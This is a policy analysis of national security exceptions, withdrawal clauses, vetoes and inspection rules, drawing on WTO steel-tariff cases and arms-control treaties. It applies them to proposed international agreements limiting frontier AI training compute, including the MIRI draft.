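Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. The panel also lightly reviewed the part of the decision it left to Russia. A state must name its security interest in good faith, and its measures must have some plausible connection to that interest. The state has to explain more when the emergency is less like armed conflict. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* notes that the United States and Saudi Arabia were relying on the self-judging reading in their own disputes.

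The ruling required nothing of Russia, so it didn't show whether a powerful state would obey an unfavourable one. The next cases, over US tariffs, did. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under a law about imports that threaten national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey were among the countries that complained. The US trade representative's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021) said that in imposing the tariffs the country was exercising a "sovereign right" that WTO members had never agreed to submit to legal review. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), the United States also argued near the end of the proceedings that there was in fact an emergency.

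In December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States in all four cases. WTO (2022) found no evidence that the United States had acted during a war or other emergency in international relations. Kobayashi's Japanese-language commentary explains that an emergency had to be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that the measure had to be linked to it in time. The panels recommended that the United States bring its tariffs into line with the rules, as Third World Network reported.

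The United States refused the same day. USTR (2022) said it would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" and did not intend to remove the tariffs. It then decided to appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because members were deadlocked over appointing its judges. This put the disputes on hold indefinitely, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*. The United States could therefore decide for itself whether the exception applied, even though the exception was formally subject to review.

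The United States also wanted WTO members to adopt an official interpretation of the exception. Under its approach, countries harmed by a security measure could bring only a "non-violation" claim, which can lead to compensation but not to a finding that anyone broke the rules. That might be reasonable for steel, where money can make up for lost sales, but it would work less well for AI because no payment would undo the training of a dangerous model.

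China had meanwhile answered the American tariffs with its own. It argued that the American measures were "safeguards", a kind of temporary protection against imports that other countries may offset. In August 2023 a panel ruled that China had retaliated illegally, according to USTR (2023). Governments that retaliate on their own authority against a doubtful security claim can therefore break the rules too.

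### Leaving a treaty lawfully

Even a treaty with no security exemption usually has a self-judging withdrawal clause. The standard wording lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The state has to give notice and often describe the events, but nobody else has to agree with its decision.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. For AI, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed six months, while the MIRI draft requires 12. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data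 centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might leave members bound by the limits while that country overtook them.

This reasoning reflects the viewpoint of the state that wants to withdraw. The remaining states would prefer a long time to respond, especially if the departing state is the one they fear. Four months seems too short for an agreement between two rivals that each worry mainly about the other.

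The MIRI draft would also make withdrawal very difficult. During the 12 months, the departing state would have to move all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approves, or disable them permanently. After that, it could still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond the precedents they could find. A small country might comply under pressure, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over most of its AI chips because it had decided to leave.

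Withdrawal can also remain disputed for decades. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, but they did not end its weapons programme.

A withdrawal clause harms other states less than a broad exemption does. A government that withdraws has to announce it, which frees its rivals to resume their own research, whereas a government that uses an exemption can do restricted research while its rivals continue to hold back. But withdrawal is all or nothing, so a dispute over one secret building could end the whole agreement.

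### Vetoes in the MIRI draft

Each founder's veto on the Executive Council can help or hinder a government that wants secrecy, depending on what happens when the two founders disagree.

| Decision | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | It cannot start |
| Special permission to exceed 10^24 FLOP | No permission |
| Challenge inspection | No inspection |
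| Finding that a party has broken the agreement | No finding |
| Emergency change to a limit or definition | It lapses after 30 days |
| Amendment | The text stays as it was |

In the first two cases, the veto narrows exemptions, because an American agency could not obtain special permission for a large training run if China objected. In the next two, it protects the accused, because either founder could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself.

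The 30-day rule is weaker than it looks. Suppose researchers discover a method that gives the same capability with a tenth of the computing. The Director-General could immediately lower the threshold for banned training from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. But if one founder wanted to use the method, it could refuse consent after 30 days, and the old threshold would return. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again. A founder might also argue that its general veto over the Technical Body lets it cancel the change on the first day.

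Amendments take effect once the Council agrees, and other parties can only recommend them. Scher and colleagues regard the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. Under this rule, neither founder could add a military exemption later without the other's consent. But removing an exemption from the original text would be just as hard, so a government that wanted one would have a strong reason to insist on it before signing.

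When the Council is deadlocked, the draft relies on Article XII, which lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions should normally follow sanctions and other peaceful measures, but they can include cyberattacks and military strikes. The Council reviews them afterwards, though a founder that carried them out could apparently block any criticism. A founder could therefore judge its own refusal to admit inspectors, and its rival could judge whether that refusal, with other evidence, justified an attack. This arrangement seems considerably more dangerous than admitting the inspectors.

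### Presuming the worst about unauthorised training

India called its nuclear test peaceful and the CIA called its bomblet defensive, and other states could not easily disprove either claim. Article II(2)(a) of the MIRI draft avoids this kind of argument about purpose with a presumption that AI development is aimed at creating superintelligence if it breaks the limits in Article IV without the Technical Body's explicit authorisation.

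For example, a defence ministry that trained a model for planning supply routes with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and no permission could not excuse the breach by showing that it only wanted to move fuel more cheaply. The presumption is easy to justify on safety grounds, because a general model trained at that scale could be dangerous whatever its developer intended. It also gives the ministry a good reason to ask for permission first.

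However, the presumption has harsh consequences. Protective Actions require evidence that a state is pursuing superintelligence, and the presumption removes the need for further proof of that aim. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so an unauthorised logistics model would legally count as an attempt to build such a system. The text doesn't specify whether the ministry could rebut the presumption.

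The presumption covers only breaches of the training limits, so it would not apply to AI agents that designed better algorithms using small experiments. Inspectors would also still have to show that the training took place. They need access to the site to do that, and the draft attaches no presumption to a refusal of access.

### Should armies be exempt at all?

The simplest approach is in Miotti's 2023 treaty draft, which would prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence for civilian and military purposes, regardless of how much computing they required.

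There is a good argument for allowing no military exemption. A system that could escape human control would be no safer in military hands. An exemption would also attract the research that the treaty forbade elsewhere, since companies could continue it under defence contracts. A complete ban gives officials and whistleblowers a clear rule that any large military training run is a breach.

Miotti's draft provides few ways to enforce the ban. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware and promise to negotiate over independent inspections later. They would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Military work would be illegal but mostly unseen, much as it is under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft also retains the "supreme interests" clause, so even the strictest position leaves the final decision to each government.

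The MIRI draft keeps the legal advantages of a complete ban while making some allowance for military secrets through lighter inspection at sensitive sites. The British trials of chemical inspections suggest that armed forces could accept this.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would go further for commercial laboratories, placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies of both countries with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. They argue that this would reveal few additional secrets, because rival states can probably steal much of the information already. They also note that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's military bases for more than two decades.

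The argument is convincing for companies but much less convincing for intelligence agencies, whose computers are better protected and hold more than AI research. The warhead inspectors could also count weapons without learning how they worked. The proposal would still help indirectly with military sites, because inspectors could estimate how many chips the army might have by subtracting the companies' chips from total sales.

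The case for a security exemption is that the great powers may not sign an agreement without one. The United States would not accept outside review of its steel tariffs, so it seems unlikely to accept it for military AI. Scher and colleagues themselves expect powerful countries to join only if the agreement suits their security interests. Finke adds that an agreement that takes away too much sovereignty makes violations more likely. A government might keep a limited promise about commercial research but cheat on a complete ban. The limited promise could still achieve a lot, since companies build the most advanced models and supply the Pentagon.

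Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, each government should want its rival's exemption to be as narrow as possible, and might accept a narrow one for itself in return. Treasury Secretary Bessent sounded less hopeful in September, when he said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

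China has its own reasons to distrust a vague security clause. A post by the state broadcaster CCTV set out two principles for talks: the two countries should first separate a "genuine security threat" from technological competition, and American rules should apply equally to American companies. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with CCTV also warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Washington had often cited "national security" when it restricted Chinese companies. If each government could decide alone what the phrase meant, China would probably expect the United States to use it the same way again.

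Full coverage with lighter inspection seems the best of the three positions for an agreement as strict as the MIRI draft, because a single uninspected military programme could defeat it. An agreement that only slows research might still work with a military exemption if the exempt computing stayed small and companies could not move their research onto it.

### A refusal at a military data centre

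Suppose the American government suspects that a Chinese army data centre, missing from the register of chip clusters, is training a model above 10^24 FLOP. China says the building holds only ordinary servers and does not want to admit inspectors. The roles could also be reversed. If the building held 2,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of their top speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 15 days.

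Under a self-judging rule, China would declare that an inspection threatened its essential security, and that would settle the legal question. The United States could protest, use its own exemption in the same way, or withdraw. If withdrawal required 12 months' notice, the data centre could complete about 25 training runs before it took effect. Slow review would not help. Ukraine's trade case took about two years and seven months, long enough for more than 60 runs. Any court or committee would need the power to have the machines switched off while it considered the claim.

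Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, China could block an inspection by withholding its consent in the Council. It would never have to refuse one, because its duty to open the site within 24 hours would begin only when the Council called for an inspection. The United States could demand an explanation, and China would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. China could repeat that the servers were ordinary, and then prevent the Council from finding a violation. The United States would then have to drop the matter, withdraw from the agreement or consider acting alone under Article XII. If a country had no seat on the Council, the two founders could order an inspection over its objections, though it might still cause delay by rejecting the proposed inspectors.

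The result would be different under the chemical treaty's rule, in which only a three-quarters vote can block an inspection. China would be unlikely to gather enough votes, so it would have a legal duty to admit the team. Soldiers could still keep the gate closed, but this would be an obvious breach, and other countries could respond without the United States first having to prove what was inside the building.

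The three-quarters rule would need adjustment for a Council with two members. One vote out of two is half, so neither founder could block an inspection alone. Each could inspect the other whenever it wanted, up to the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year. The New START treaty similarly allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections of each other's nuclear bases a year without a veto. The founders could keep the consensus rule for changing the agreement and drop it for inspections within the yearly limit.

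### Limits on computing and time

If governments insist on an exemption, they can still limit how they use it. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis) observes that GATT Article XXI restricts when a member may act for security reasons but leaves it free to choose almost any means. An AI agreement could also restrict the means. Each government could decide what it needed to keep secret, while an outside body checked conditions that did not depend on anyone's view of national security, such as the number of chips.

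A declared cap on exempt computing is the easiest condition to check. About 80 H100-equivalents, running all year at 40% of their top speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP, so an exempt site of that size could complete at most one banned training run a year. Armies would want far more chips than this, but an allowance of 10,000 would be enough for about 125 such runs a year.

The cap should therefore apply only to computers that inspectors cannot examine at all. An army could own any number of other chips if it accepted at least the lighter form of inspection. Like other limits on computing, the cap would be much better at restricting the training of large models than at restricting small experiments.

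If an exemption expired after two years unless both founders agreed to renew it, either founder could use its veto to end the exemption, whereas a veto can keep a permanent exemption in place. Regular renewal would also give the founders a chance to lower the computing cap as methods improve.

Finke considers fixed time limits easy to verify but, when discussing the expiry of a whole agreement, warns that people can prepare for the date and lobby over renewal. An army that expected to lose its exemption might hurry its most valuable research. A founder could also threaten to leave the agreement if its rival refused to renew. Shrinking the allowance gradually, for example by a quarter every six months, would help because no single date would matter as much.

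### Equal allowances

Each state could have the same exempt allowance. Goldstein and Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. The Washington Naval Treaty shows the danger of unequal limits. It limited Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain, which many Japanese officers resented, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934.

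But equal computing would not produce equal results. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead came entirely from better methods, and methods improved threefold a year, the United States could get nearly twice as much from the same number of chips. China might ask for a larger allowance to compensate, but the United States would almost certainly refuse. Equal allowances are still the most realistic choice because both governments can check them and explain them at home.

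Other countries would have a fair complaint if only the founders received allowances, as non-nuclear states did about safeguards. But giving every member 80 uninspected chips would greatly increase the total number of uninspected chips, and allies might divide research among themselves. Giving other members smaller allowances and banning them from pooling their chips would reduce this risk, but it would not satisfy everyone.

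### A duty to offer other evidence

The most useful addition to the MIRI draft would be the Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to provide other evidence of compliance when inspectors are refused full access. A government could keep inspectors out of a particular room, but it would then have to offer power records, a chip count, an automated review that reported only whether banned training had taken place, or something similar. It could choose the evidence that revealed least about its secrets.

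The duty needs a deadline and a consequence. Suppose the host had five days to offer evidence, and the Technical Body then decided whether it resolved the suspicion. If it did not, the agreement could presume that the site was breaking the rules until the host showed otherwise. A host doing lawful work could usually offer convincing evidence, while one hiding a large training run would find this much harder and could not simply wait for the Council to deadlock. For this to work, the accused founder would have to give up its veto over the decision.

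Some innocent hosts would fail the test because their secrets were too closely connected to the evidence. The presumption should therefore require the disputed computers to be shut down, with inspectors confirming from outside that they draw no power, but it should not by itself count as evidence for Protective Actions. An army would temporarily lose the use of one data centre, which is a serious loss, but it could end the shutdown by providing better evidence.
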